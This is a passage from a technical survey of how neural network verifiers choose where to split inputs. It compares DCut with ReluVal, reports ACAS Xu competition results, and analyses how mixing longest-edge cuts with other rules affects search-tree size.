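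DCut sometimes finished with far fewer verified pieces than ReluVal. On one instance of property 3, DCut had 64 and ReluVal had 33,000. On one instance of property 1, DCut had 17,532 and ReluVal had 621,592. The paper gives no average ratio.

According to the paper's conclusion, DCut's average depth is lower, but the paper's figures contradict this for more than half of the instances. Depth is especially misleading here because DCut can divide a problem into three parts. A neuron deep in the network has separate lower and upper linear bounds, so there may be one region where it is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and one where the bounds don't determine which. A tree with three-way cuts can therefore hold more pieces than a tree of bisections of the same depth.

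DCut was usually slower because each piece takes more computation. It solves linear programs to check that a piece isn't empty and to find its range along the new axes. These programs are small, since they involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far, but ReluVal solves none. DCut also computes the bounds on each piece twice, once with the new axes and once with the original ones. It still took less than 10 seconds on 90.62% of the instances, averaging 0.69 seconds on those, and its longest run took 145.65 seconds.

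Some of the reduction in subproblems comes from DCut's tighter relaxation, taken from ReluVal's successor Neurify, rather than from slanted cuts. In the corner box of the max example, ReluVal's relaxation would give an upper bound of 1 + p. If the box is square, this bound exceeds 1 by twice as much as the bound from the tighter relaxation. Halving the error along a slanted boundary with five inputs could reduce the number of boxes by a factor of up to 16, even with ordinary coordinate cuts.

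DCut also stores the facts it has established about each neuron, and the proof in the max example depends on this. After the cut along x = y, the half with y ≥ x is a triangle, which DCut encloses in a rotated rectangle. The upper bound on that rectangle is 1.5, the same as before the cut. DCut then returns to the original square but keeps the fact that the neuron is on. The output therefore simplifies to y, which is at most 1, and this completes the proof.

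Comparing DCut with a version of ReluVal that has Neurify's relaxation and remembered bounds would separate these effects, but Hjort and Rezine compare it only with ReluVal itself. Their results show that the input set can often be divided into far fewer parts. It is unknown how much of this reduction no coordinate rule could achieve.

### How hard the benchmark still is

Verifying ACAS Xu once took days. In the 2024 competition, the five leading tools solved between 179 and 186 of the 186 instances, according to the results reproduced in *Out of the Shadows*. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The verifier in *Out of the Shadows*, which is part of the CORA toolbox, later solved 185 on a laptop.

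So few instances remain unsolved that competition scores can no longer distinguish good selection rules from mediocre ones on this benchmark. The organisers dropped the bonus for speed in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues) and did not restore it in 2026 (Ladner and colleagues). A tool now gets the same 10 points for solving an instance whether it takes one second or 115, so a rule that halves the search tree improves the score only if it lets the tool solve another instance within the 116-second limit.

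The competition reports are more useful as a record of what developers choose to use:

- Alpha-beta-CROWN came first in both 2025 and 2026. Its two most common input rules, according to Li and colleagues, are the longest edge and the coefficient score.
- PyRAT came third in both years and can use *ReCIPH* when it cuts inputs.
- CORA came fourth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. Its developers proposed the enclosure gradient.

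No entrant's description in either year mentions shadow prices or lookahead for inputs. The rules in use need little computation beyond the bounds, which suits tools that process thousands of boxes at once. The final rankings aren't evidence for any of these rules, because they combine results from two dozen benchmarks, most of which have too many inputs for coordinate cuts. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, combined plain interval bounds with input cuts and scored zero. Its developer attributes this partly to a bug that produced invalid counterexamples, so the score is weak evidence about the method.

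The 2026 competition also included harder problems derived from ACAS Xu. Relusplitter rewrites an existing network so that its outputs stay the same but some decided neurons become undecided. ACAS Xu is one of its four sources of networks.

A rewrite of this kind can make a selection rule choose a worse dimension. In the example network, h1 is always on and equals x1 + 3. Replacing it with ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) + 3 leaves the output unchanged but adds two undecided neurons. The root bound falls from −0.6 to −0.9. DPNeurifyFV's score for x1 rises from 0 to 12, while x3 still scores 2, so the rule now cuts x1 first and needs 7 nodes instead of 3. Lookahead still cuts x3 and finishes in 3 nodes, because the bound on both halves is 0.1.

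Two more ACAS Xu benchmarks, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", appeared in the extended track, with 50 instances each. They use a new file format that can express properties of several networks, or of several runs of one network. A verifier comparing two runs with independent inputs would have ten coordinates to choose from instead of five, and a poor choice would waste correspondingly more computation.

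### Switching between rules

A verifier can use more than one rule. Boetius and colleagues mixed regular longest-edge cuts into lookahead, and the alpha-beta-CROWN settings in MathWorks's example appear to change rules on hard problems. At every cut, CORA chooses whether to split an input or a neuron.

Mixing in the longest edge can rescue a rule that would otherwise never finish. Consider again

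f = 0.3 − 2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.01t, with x and t in [−1, 1].

With tuned slopes, a verifier that uses only the coefficient score keeps cutting t and never cuts x. If it uses the longest edge at every second level, it cuts t at the root and then x in both halves, where x is now the longer edge. This completes the proof with 7 nodes, compared with 3 for the best tree.

The longest-edge cuts may be useless on problems where the main rule works well. Suppose the main rule would prove a property with 10 cuts on every path. If every second cut goes to an irrelevant input, each path needs 9 extra cuts and the tree has 512 times as many leaves. With an irrelevant cut at every fifth level, there are 2 extra cuts and 4 times as many leaves, and at every tenth level the number of leaves only doubles. Cutting the longest edge at every k-th level guarantees progress for any fixed k, so a fairly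 large k is safer.

Hjort and Rezine instead suggest switching the kind of cut, using quicker methods for most problems and keeping DCut for properties that depend on strong correlations between inputs, where they suspect it helps most. DCut did better on property 3 than on property 1, but they leave open how a verifier could recognise such a property in advance.
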